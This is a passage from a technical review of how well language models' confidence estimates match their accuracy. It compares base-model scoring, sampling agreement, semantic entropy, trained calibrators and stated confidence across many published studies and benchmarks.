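Tan and colleagues attribute this to better calibration in larger base models. Larger models also answer more TriviaQA questions correctly, which leaves less room for overconfidence, so the table can't show whether their explanation is right.

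Replacing the linear map with a small three-layer neural network made little difference. The network had an average ECE of 0.123 on three datasets, against 0.138 for the linear map, but the network was worse on TriviaQA for two of the three models. The linear map's good performance suggests that tuning leaves some of the information about uncertainty in the hidden states.

The training target mattered more. When the researchers trained the map to match only the direction of the base model's hidden states, ECE on TriviaQA rose to between 0.50 and 0.61. A likely reason is that the length of a hidden state sets the scale of the logits, much as a temperature does, and training on direction alone does not constrain that length.

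Tan and colleagues trained the map for Llama 3.1 8B on one of the four free-form datasets and tested it on the others. On average, ECE was 0.0005 lower than with a map trained on the test dataset's own questions. In the same test, transferring an ordinary temperature raised ECE by 0.089.

The labelled temperature's calibration worsened more in transfer, but it was still better on average than BaseCal-Proj's because its error had started much lower. With matched training data, Llama's average ECE on these four datasets was 0.06 for the labelled temperature and 0.20 for BaseCal-Proj. After transfer, the figures were about 0.15 and 0.20. The advantage of BaseCal-Proj is that its error is predictable and it needs no labels.

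Both Luo and colleagues and Tan and colleagues also report that their methods help users decide which answers to accept. They set a threshold, such as a confidence of 0.8, and show that the answers above it are more often right after the correction than before. This would happen even if discrimination had not improved, because lowering an overconfident model's scores leaves fewer answers above the threshold. A stricter threshold on the original scores could have had the same effect. A fair test would compare accuracy on the same number of accepted answers before and after the correction, or compare AUROC.

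### Base-model confidence on reasoning models

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) did measure AUROC, and the base model scored poorly. The paper tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the multilingual PolyMath, and three sets of factual questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions.

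The researchers took the probabilities that the matching base model gave to the tokens of each reply, once for the whole reply and once with the reasoning left out. For comparison, they computed self-consistency from 100 further responses by the tuned model. The table gives ECE and then AUROC, averaged over the five models. Their version of ECE squares the gap in each bin, which gives large gaps more weight, so these ECE figures are not directly comparable with those above.

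| Test | Base model, whole reply | Base model, answer only | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.401 / 0.385 | 0.807 / 0.490 | 0.037 / 0.795 |
| PolyMath | 0.362 / 0.353 | 0.675 / 0.544 | 0.064 / 0.903 |
| SciQ | 0.245 / 0.418 | 0.608 / 0.397 | 0.168 / 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 0.245 / 0.357 | 0.479 / 0.504 | 0.123 / 0.894 |
| WebQuestions | 0.136 / 0.429 | 0.346 / 0.480 | 0.204 / 0.718 |

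Self-consistency had a lower ECE than the base model's confidence in the whole reply everywhere except on WebQuestions. The base model's AUROC is a more serious problem, because most of the figures are below 0.5, which is chance. When it scored whole replies, the base model tended to give higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. Recalibration could lower its ECE but could not fix this without changing the order of the answers.

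The base model was underconfident on GSM8K. The five models got about 91% of these problems right, so even a confidence of 1 on every answer would have been only 9 points too high. An ECE of 0.81 therefore means that the base model gave the answers very low probabilities. This is unsurprising, because the reasoning was left out and few people or models can answer a word problem without working through it.

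TriviaQA appears both here and in Tan and colleagues' tests, where base-model confidence did well, so the choice of questions can't explain the difference. Reply length probably explains much of it. Tan and colleagues asked for brief answers, while the Qwen3 models averaged about 500 to 1,700 tokens per reply on the factual questions.

Averaging token probabilities over a long reply gives almost no information about the answer. Zollo and colleagues used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose a reply has 1,000 tokens, the last token is the answer, and the other 999 have a geometric mean probability of 0.700. The confidence is 0.700 if the base model gives the answer a probability of 0.99, and 0.699 if it gives 0.10. The score mainly measures how predictable the reasoning is. It could even do worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones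 if models repeat themselves when they are stuck, because repeated text is easy to predict, though the paper does not test this.

Leaving out the reasoning solves that problem, but the base model then has to judge an answer without seeing the many steps the tuned model took to reach it. Zollo and colleagues suggest that long reasoning and greatly improved abilities make the tuned model's replies too different from what the base model would write. This is a more severe form of the disagreement problem from DACA. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues is consistent with this, since it predicts calibration only where a base model can tell in advance which answer it is likely to reach.

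The prompts may also have put the base models at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues gave five worked examples with every question, while Zollo and colleagues gave none and asked for the final answer inside a special box. That unfamiliar format could make a base model look underconfident.

Another possible cause is the base models' own training. Developers now often include instructions and worked solutions in pretraining, so a recent base model may already resemble a tuned one. There are two reasons to doubt that this matters much here. First, developers still train on this text with log loss, which by Nakkiran and colleagues' argument should preserve calibration on similar questions. Second, Luo and colleagues successfully used a Qwen3 base model as a reference for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter.

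The Qwen3 results are therefore stronger evidence against using a base model to score long replies than against using base models as references in general. Nobody has yet shown how to use a base model as a reference for a reasoning model. The base model cannot judge the answer without the reasoning, but including the reasoning overwhelms it. Zollo and colleagues did not use the base model in their own method, which learns from how often a model's sampled answers agree.

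## Does sampling several answers recover the lost uncertainty?

A tuned model may give different answers when asked the same question several times, and this disagreement can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. Measuring the disagreement doesn't require labelled questions or a base model. For reasoning models, agreement among samples gives much better confidence estimates than token probabilities do. But tuning makes many models give the same answer more often, and sampling cannot expose an error that a model makes every time.

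### Two measures of agreement

Researchers draw k responses to a question and group those that mean the same. If group c contains n_c responses, the self-consistency of its answer is

confidence(c) = n_c / k

Semantic entropy measures how widely the responses spread over the groups:

H = −Σ_c (n_c / k) ln(n_c / k)

It is zero when all the responses agree and ln k when no two of them do.

Suppose ten responses fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The most common answer has a self-consistency of 0.7, and the semantic entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. If the other three responses had all differed from each other, the entropy would have been 0.94, but the self-consistency would still have been 0.7. Entropy is not a probability, so researchers mostly use it to rank answers and judge it by AUROC.

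Both measures depend on the grouping. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two responses in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model. In one case, some responses dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method split them into two groups and so wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

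Ten responses also give only a rough estimate. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, that answer's share of ten responses has a standard error of 0.14. With 100 responses, the standard error falls to 0.05.

### Why samples can reveal hidden doubt

A reasoning model writes some reasoning r and then an answer a. The overall probability of that answer to question x is a sum over all the reasoning the model might have written:

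p(a|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) · p(a|x, r)

The probability of the answer tokens in a single reply is conditional on the reasoning in that reply. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem lead to 12 and the other half to 15. Once an attempt has reached either answer, the model writes it with a probability close to 1, so every reply looks certain. Sampling many whole replies estimates the probability of each answer across all the reasoning the model might produce, which gives 12 a confidence of about 0.5.

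Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on up to five sets of questions each, for 36 combinations of model and question set. Self-consistency over 100 responses was much better calibrated than the probability of the answer tokens, with an average ECE of 0.09 compared with 0.30. It also distinguished correct from incorrect answers better, with an average AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.62.

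Sampling also helps with short answers that can be worded in many ways. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, sampled ten answers from Google's PaLM, a base model, and counted how many matched its most likely answer. On TriviaQA, using this count as the confidence score gave an ECE of 0.05, against 0.21 for the probability of the answer's exact wording. AUROC rose only from 0.83 to 0.84, so most of the benefit came from bringing confidence closer to actual accuracy rather than from better separating right answers from wrong ones.

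When the answer is a single token, sampling adds no information beyond the model's answer probabilities. If a tuned model gives option A a probability of 0.99, about 99 of 100 responses will choose A. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) used sampling to estimate answer probabilities for RLHF models whose probabilities were not available.

### The effect of temperature

Self-consistency depends on the sampling temperature. If a model gives a question's three single-token answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the top answer's share of the responses averages 0.70 at a temperature of 1, 0.91 at 0.5 and 0.59 at 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore look overconfident at 0.5. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at 1 and Cole and colleagues at 0.5, so the calibration errors they report are not directly comparable.

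Sampling at a temperature above 1 can correct for a model's overconfidence, as it did in the tests by Lamb and colleagues. But choosing the right temperature takes labelled questions, which removes one of the main advantages of sampling. A high temperature also makes unlikely tokens more common throughout the reasoning in a long response, which can cause new mistakes.

Moderate changes in sampling temperature may matter little for reasoning models. Zollo and colleagues sampled the extra responses they used to train their calibrator at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and found no significant difference on two models.

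### Results on tuned models

In the best-known test of semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) drew ten responses per question from six tuned models in the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic word problems, and some came from Google searches.

Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed without grouping by meaning scored 0.69, and so did a classifier trained on the models' hidden states. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

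These results show that the tuned models' samples still contained useful information about their errors. They don't show how much information tuning had removed, because the researchers tested no base models and measured discrimination rather than calibration.

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* that confidence based on agreement among sampled answers had a lower calibration error than existing corrections applied after training. Larger models, more samples and written explanations improved calibration, but instruction tuning made it harder.

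The large comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues supports this, but its results for individual models depend heavily on whether the model reasons before answering. On their harder mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of about 0.03 or less when answering immediately, while the tuned version's error was above 0.5. When both reasoned first, the base model's error was 0.20 and the tuned model's was 0.13. The 14-billion-parameter versions gave similar results.

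The error above 0.5 may be partly due to format. Qwen models often reasoned even when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded replies that were too long. With reasoning, which is closer to how people use these models, the tuned versions were no worse than their base models.

### When the samples are all alike

Preference collapse also makes tuned models give the same answer repeatedly. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), developers usually set β, the weight of the KL penalty, between 0.01 and 0.1. If two answers are equally likely before tuning and only 60% of people prefer one of them, tuning with a β of 0.1 raises that answer's probability to 0.98, and ten samples then all agree 84% of the time.

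In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens on 200 TruthfulQA questions. The table shows the share of questions on which all ten responses fell into one group.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After all tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | – | 28.5% |
| Zephyr (from Mistral-7B) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tülu 3 (from Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

When all the sampled answers to a question agree, semantic entropy is zero and can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Tuning made this a serious problem for Qwen3 but hardly affected Tülu 3, so how a developer tunes a model seems to matter a great deal.

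The percentages are approximate, because Liu grouped responses by how many pairs of adjacent characters they shared. Under this rule, "The capital is Lyon" and "The capital is Nice" count as the same answer. A method based on numerical representations of meaning put all the responses in one group about twice as often.

Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with five responses per question, all five agreed on 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and still agreed on 38% at 1.5.

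Models can be badly overconfident even when their samples vary. For example, a model that gives an answer eight times out of ten is overconfident if such answers are right half the time. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the DPO version of Mistral-7B, a Zephyr model, was badly miscalibrated, and Liu saw complete agreement among Zephyr's samples on only 4% of questions, though the two papers used different questions.

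*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models tuned from the same base, Think and Instruct. Think lost most of its variety during SFT, and Instruct lost most during DPO. Over 15 tasks, the effective number of different meanings among a model's responses fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The wording stayed as varied or became more varied, so a user could see ten differently phrased responses and mistake them for independent support.

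On grade-school math, sampling 16 responses produced almost no more variety in meaning than sampling one. This lack of variety may be harmless, because a model that solves nearly every problem should give the same answer each time. Losing variety harms calibration only where agreement among responses increases faster than accuracy.

### Training a calibrator on pairs of responses

Sampling many responses to every question is slow and expensive. Zollo and colleagues therefore designed Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), which needs only one response per question once it is in use.

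To set it up, they draw two responses to each of several hundred unlabelled questions and record whether the answers agree. A single comparison is a very noisy measure of self-consistency, but it is correct on average. If the model would repeat its first answer 70% of the time, the second response agrees with probability 0.7.

BASC then pools questions with similar scores. Suppose 100 replies each have an average token probability of about 0.9, and the second answer agrees with the first in 65 of them. BASC gives new replies with that token probability a confidence of 0.65. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises.

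This version, BASC-TP, only rescales token probabilities. Another version, BASC-L, first gets a better score by training a logistic regression to predict agreement from the model's hidden state at the end of its reply. It then recalibrates this score on separate pairs.

The table gives averages over the 36 combinations, using the ordinary ECE. The last row shows results for BASC-L when it learns from correct answers instead of agreement.

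| Method | Responses per new question | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the whole reply | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| BASC-TP | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC-L, trained on pairs | 1 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Self-consistency | 100 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Trained on correct answers | 1 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

BASC removes more than half of the calibration error without any labels. Its ECE is lower than that of the self-consistency it learns to predict, but that does not mean it contains more information. BASC gives the same confidence to many questions whose self-consistency differs, so cases where agreement is too high can cancel out cases where it is too low. This also makes BASC much worse than 100 samples at picking out wrong answers, as the Brier score and AUROC show.

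In a comparison using five responses per training question, BASC-L worked equally well when Zollo and colleagues replaced the model's hidden state with one from Gemma-3-4B, a small outside model given the question and reply. The method can therefore be used with closed models. The result also suggests that much of what BASC-L learns is which questions and replies look difficult, rather than information available only inside the tuned model.

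The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee covers agreement, not correctness. Among answers with confidence c, the calibration gap obeys

|accuracy − c| ≤ |agreement − c| + |accuracy − agreement|

Here agreement is the average self-consistency of those answers. The guarantee is that the first term on the right, averaged over new questions, approaches zero as the number of training pairs grows, provided that the new questions come from the same source. It does not limit the second term. If a model repeats its answers 90% of the time and is right 60% of the time, BASC can reduce the first term to zero and still be overconfident by 30 percentage points.

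The guarantee is also weak for small training sets. The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/6) · √(ln n), which is still 0.90 for the 400 questions in these experiments, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The measured results are much better evidence that the method works.

BASC-L was better calibrated on mathematics, with an average ECE of 0.05, than on factual questions, where the average was 0.12 and agreement is a poorer guide to correctness. When Zollo and colleagues trained it on one set of factual questions and tested it on another, the ECE rose to 0.16, still well below the 0.29 for raw token probabilities. BASC-TP transferred less reliably. When they trained it on one of the two sets of mathematics problems and tested it on the other, its ECE was 0.14, worse than the 0.10 with no correction.

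### Errors that the model repeats every time

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a similar but wrong one. They warned that the method would not catch errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

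*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied these consistent errors. They count an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They tested nine tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on science questions from SciQ.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models, and agreement between samples becomes less useful for finding errors.

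How often all the samples give the same wrong answer depends on the questions and the sampling temperature. Tan, Sun and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes complete agreement more likely. If a model gives a wrong single-token answer a probability of 0.9 and another single-token answer 0.1, all 15 samples repeat the error 83% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but 21% of the time at a temperature of 1.

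Liu's results on all 790 TruthfulQA questions allow a rough estimate of how often a model repeats the same error in every sample. All ten responses fell into one group on 40% of the questions, and a judge model marked 45% of the answers wrong. Semantic entropy was almost useless for finding the errors, with an AUROC of about 0.51 on a subset of the questions. If answers with complete agreement were wrong about as often as the rest, the model repeated an error on nearly a fifth of the questions. TruthfulQA is especially difficult because its questions invite misconceptions, so the rate should be lower on questions that don't.

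Tan, Sun and colleagues then compared several ways of detecting errors. The table gives AUROC averaged over four tuned models and both sets of questions. A probe is a small neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise errors from a model's hidden states. The researchers trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
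|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Probability of "True" when asked | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probes on its own and another model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors largely because these errors are defined by complete agreement among the sampled answers. Complete agreement is the strongest sign of confidence that sampling can give, and some right answers have less of it. Drawing more samples would not help. The probe did better, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors that is missing from the model's answers.

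A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. The researchers gave the original model's answer to the second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two scores.

The benefit comes partly from the second model's greater knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, a probe on its own hidden states detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.83. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.87 alone, and combining the two raised this only to 0.88. Adding a second model with just 3 billion parameters still raised the score from 0.83 to 0.85, so a different model can help even if it is not a better one.

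It is unclear how many of these errors tuning creates. Tan, Sun and colleagues tested only tuned models, and suggest that possible causes include misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training. A base model that is calibrated at a temperature of 1 is rarely wrong when nearly all its samples agree. But Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect even base models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, because its questions are unlike ordinary text.

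Detecting repeated errors therefore requires information from outside the samples, such as another model or labelled examples. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes changing the samples by rewarding the model during training when agreement among its responses matches their correctness.

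## Does asking the model how sure it is work better?

Asking a model for its confidence takes one short reply, while measuring agreement takes many. It may also catch errors that a model repeats in every sample, because a model can give an answer and still rate it as doubtful. The confidence that tuned models state is often closer to their accuracy than their token probabilities are, but it is usually still too high. It is better for ranking answers than for estimating how likely each one is to be right, and in models from 2023 it often ranked them poorly too.

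### Two ways of asking

A model can include its confidence in the text of its reply, as a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". Researchers can also show the model a question with the answer it gave, ask whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and measure the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Kadavath and colleagues tested this measure in 2022 and called it P(True).

Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt improved the calibration of the base models' values more than it improved AUROC. The models also judged their short answers better when the prompt listed five answers sampled from the same model. For instance, when a model judged "James Monroe" as the third US president, the prompt also listed its other answers, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams and George Washington. The list helped less with long answers, such as computer programs.

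P(True) has worked less well on tuned models. Tan and colleagues measured it for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B on their five datasets. Its average ECE was 0.370, the same as for the models' ordinary token probabilities. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.287.

### The first broad test on RLHF models

In 2023, *Just Ask for Calibration* compared ways of getting confidence estimates from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The researchers used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, and all 817 from TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

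In the main prompts, the model gave one, two or four guesses in a single reply, with a probability for each. The guess with the highest probability counted as its answer. For comparison, the researchers sampled ten answers from each model and used the share of the most common one as that answer's probability. The table gives the ECE from the ten samples, then from one stated guess, then from four.

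| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

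Asking for four guesses gave a lower ECE than sampling in 14 of the 15 cases. On SciQ, asking GPT-3.5 for a single guess helped very little, and nearly all the improvement came from listing alternatives. The researchers took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they first consider why they might be wrong. Listing alternatives may also help for a simpler reason. If a model tries to keep its probabilities from adding up to more than 1, giving some to three other guesses leaves less for the first.

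Small changes to the prompt could matter as much as the choice of method. On SciQ, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.234 when it gave its answer and confidence together, but 0.340 when the researchers asked for its confidence in a follow-up message. Asking it to explain its reasoning before answering didn't help either. P(True), which the researchers also estimated by sampling, was worse than the ten-sample estimate on all three datasets.

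Phrases worked about as well as numbers. The researchers converted each phrase into a probability using a survey of 123 people, which gave GPT-3.5 an ECE of 0.166 on SciQ. ECE fell to 0.064 when they replaced each survey value with the fraction of answers given with that phrase that were correct on other SciQ questions. This correction needs labelled questions.

The paper also reports an "AUC", which is easy to confuse with AUROC. To compute it, the researchers accepted only the most confident answers, measured their accuracy, and averaged that accuracy over every possible share of accepted answers. The result depends on both the model's overall accuracy and how well its confidence ranks the answers. If the ranking were random, this AUC would be close to the model's overall accuracy, while AUROC would be 0.5.

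On SciQ, asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses cut ECE by three-quarters but raised the AUC only from 0.752 to 0.763. On TriviaQA, the AUC rose from 0.869 to 0.896. GPT-4's AUC changed by no more than 0.01 on these two datasets but rose from 0.462 to 0.619 on TruthfulQA. So, except on TruthfulQA, asking mostly lowered the models' confidence and did little to show which answers were wrong.

Temperature scaling can also lower confidence, so if that was the main benefit of asking the model, scaling should have provided much of the same benefit. But after the researchers fitted a temperature for GPT-3.5 on SciQ, the ten-sample estimate still had an ECE of 0.180, against 0.051 for four guesses. Much of this difference probably comes from using so few samples. If all ten samples agree, the estimated probability is exactly 1, and no temperature can lower it. Temperature scaling might have done much better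 with the models' real token probabilities, which the companies did not provide.

The other models gave weaker results. With one guess, Claude 1 was worse calibrated on SciQ than with sampling. With four guesses it was better calibrated, but its AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.667. Llama-2-70B-Chat, whose token probabilities were less well calibrated than its base model's, also had a lower ECE and a lower AUC on SciQ with four guesses. The AUC may have fallen partly because the prompt led to worse answers, but the better-calibrated confidence scores still didn't help in choosing which answers to accept.

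### High, round numbers

All three of those datasets test factual knowledge. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2023) covered a wider range, including arithmetic, law and ethics. The models it tested mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

With a simple prompt, GPT-4's average ECE across eight datasets was 0.18 and its AUROC was 0.63. GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.38 and an AUROC of 0.55, only a little better than chance. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on grade-school math problems, it answered 93.6% correctly and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was 0.064, but its confidence did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

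Xiong and colleagues tried several other prompts, including the request for several guesses. These often reduced ECE, but AUROC stayed low and no prompt was best in every setting. Sampling several responses was better for finding errors. For GPT-3.5, using agreement among five responses instead of a single confidence stated after step-by-step reasoning raised the average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73.

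Tan and colleagues also found mixed results on newer open models. For the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities on Natural Questions (0.27 against 0.45) but a higher one on MMLU (0.20 against 0.11). For Olmo2-7B on MMLU, using stated confidence reduced ECE from 0.25 to 0.15 but barely changed the Brier score (0.27 to 0.28). The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so stated confidence was probably worse at separating them.

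Averaged over all the datasets, stated confidence also had an ECE of 0.287, much worse than the 0.164 that the same researchers got by scoring the answers with the base model. Asking the tuned model how sure it is still improves on its raw probabilities.

### Rescaling stated probabilities

Temperature scaling can correct a stated confidence like any other, but it starts from logits, and a model states probabilities. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect of mistakenly feeding those probabilities into softmax as though they were logits.

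If a model labels a film review "positive" with probability 0.99 and "negative" with 0.01, softmax turns these probabilities into 0.73 and 0.27, which is nearly the largest gap it can produce from two numbers between 0 and 1. This makes an overconfident model look underconfident, so the fitted temperature is below 1. In one test it was 0.31.

The solution is to take the logarithm of each stated probability first. This gives the same result as raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and renormalizing them, as in ordinary temperature scaling. Renormalizing also makes the probabilities add up to 1, which the stated ones don't always do.

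The researchers tested the corrected method on Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral. When the models sorted sentences into six emotions, ECE fell from 0.071 to 0.033 for Claude 2, from 0.078 to 0.039 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and from 0.169 to 0.049 for Mixtral. On a harder task with 60 possible labels, it fell from 0.145 to 0.072, from 0.111 to 0.078, and from 0.153 to 0.100, respectively. But Claude 3 Sonnet's log loss on the emotion task rose from 2.11 to 2.30, so a lower ECE did not always mean better probabilities.

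When a model gives one confidence number per answer, rescaling can achieve less if those numbers cluster. If the model gives 95% to most of its answers, rescaling assigns them all the same corrected value, so the corrected values don't show which of those answers to check.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

The studies from 2023 found little benefit from asking a model to think step by step. Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, do better. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary tuned models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons.

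On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, although the two models were about equally accurate. The ordinary model gave more than 80% of its answers a confidence of around 85% or 95%, while the reasoning model used a wider range. Discrimination improved much less, with AUROC rising from 0.769 to 0.782. The AUROC gain was larger from GLM-4 to GLM-Z1, rising from 0.675 to 0.777.

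The paper's comparison of Qwen3 with and without long reasoning is not safe to rely on. The paper lists identical results on every dataset for Qwen3 with reasoning and for QwQ, a different model, so one set is probably a copying error. This would otherwise have been the cleanest comparison, because Qwen3 uses the same weights in both modes.

Yoon and colleagues also interrupted models partway through their reasoning to ask for their answer and confidence. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned, while the ordinary models showed no clear improvement. Calibration got worse when the researchers removed passages in which a model explored alternatives or went back on an earlier step. Ordinary models improved when examples in the prompt demonstrated this kind of reasoning. This suggests that considering other answers matters more than writing at length, which would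 also fit the benefit of asking for four guesses.

More reasoning does not always improve a model's confidence estimates. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from climate reports and asked it to predict how confident the experts had been in them. Its predictions were on average 6 percentage points too high without reasoning and 21 points too high with up to 384 tokens of reasoning. This task measures how well a model matches experts' confidence in a statement, so a model could do badly on it and still judge its own answers well.

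*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) did look at models' own answers, and found that moving from low to high reasoning effort raised ECE by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But this analysis included only questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, and when every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence. The result shows that extra reasoning made the models more confident in some wrong answers. It doesn't show that extra reasoning harmed calibration overall, because the analysis left out any questions that it helped the models get right.

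By contrast, *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) compared chains of thought at a fixed setting and found that longer ones went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1. The models were therefore less confident on questions they got wrong more often. Hard questions probably cause both the long reasoning and the errors, so this does not show that cutting the reasoning short would help.

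The best evidence on a newer model comes from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5 on the same questions at three levels of effort. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high effort. Some reasoning helped, but the highest setting showed no sign of a further gain.

### Frontier models on hard questions

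*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required precise arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others were nearly impossible to answer, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. Each model stated a probability for its chosen answer. A model that guessed at random and stated 25% confidence each time would have a Brier score of 0.1875.

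Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question, so not all models are overconfident anymore.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions, so stating 82.7% every time would have scored 0.143. Its actual confidences improved on that by 0.040. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time and still scored 0.105, about half of the 0.208 from a constant confidence. By this comparison, the volunteer's confidence was much more informative than the model's.

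How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the difficulty of the test. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones. This happens when stated confidence changes less than accuracy does. If a model's stated confidence is about 80% on every test, it is 30 points too high when the model gets half the answers right and 15 points too low when it gets 95% right.

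The hardest widely used test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy. When the test first appeared, the models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%. In late 2026, the ten most accurate entries had calibration errors from 20% to 57%.

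Much of this improvement may come from better answers rather than better confidence estimates. The leading entry answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 39%. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 94% confidence would have the same error. The second entry, with 46.5% accuracy and a 20% error, must have been more cautious than that. Its average confidence was at most about 67%, because this kind of error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

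The test was also designed to be hard, so contributors could submit only questions that several leading models of the time had failed, which selects for questions on which models are confidently wrong. Even a calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it had got them wrong. This problem matters less for models released later.

With open research problems, the model instead has to predict whether it will succeed before it tries. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (August 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, giving itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the model's stated chance of success averaged 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%, with computer-checked proofs.

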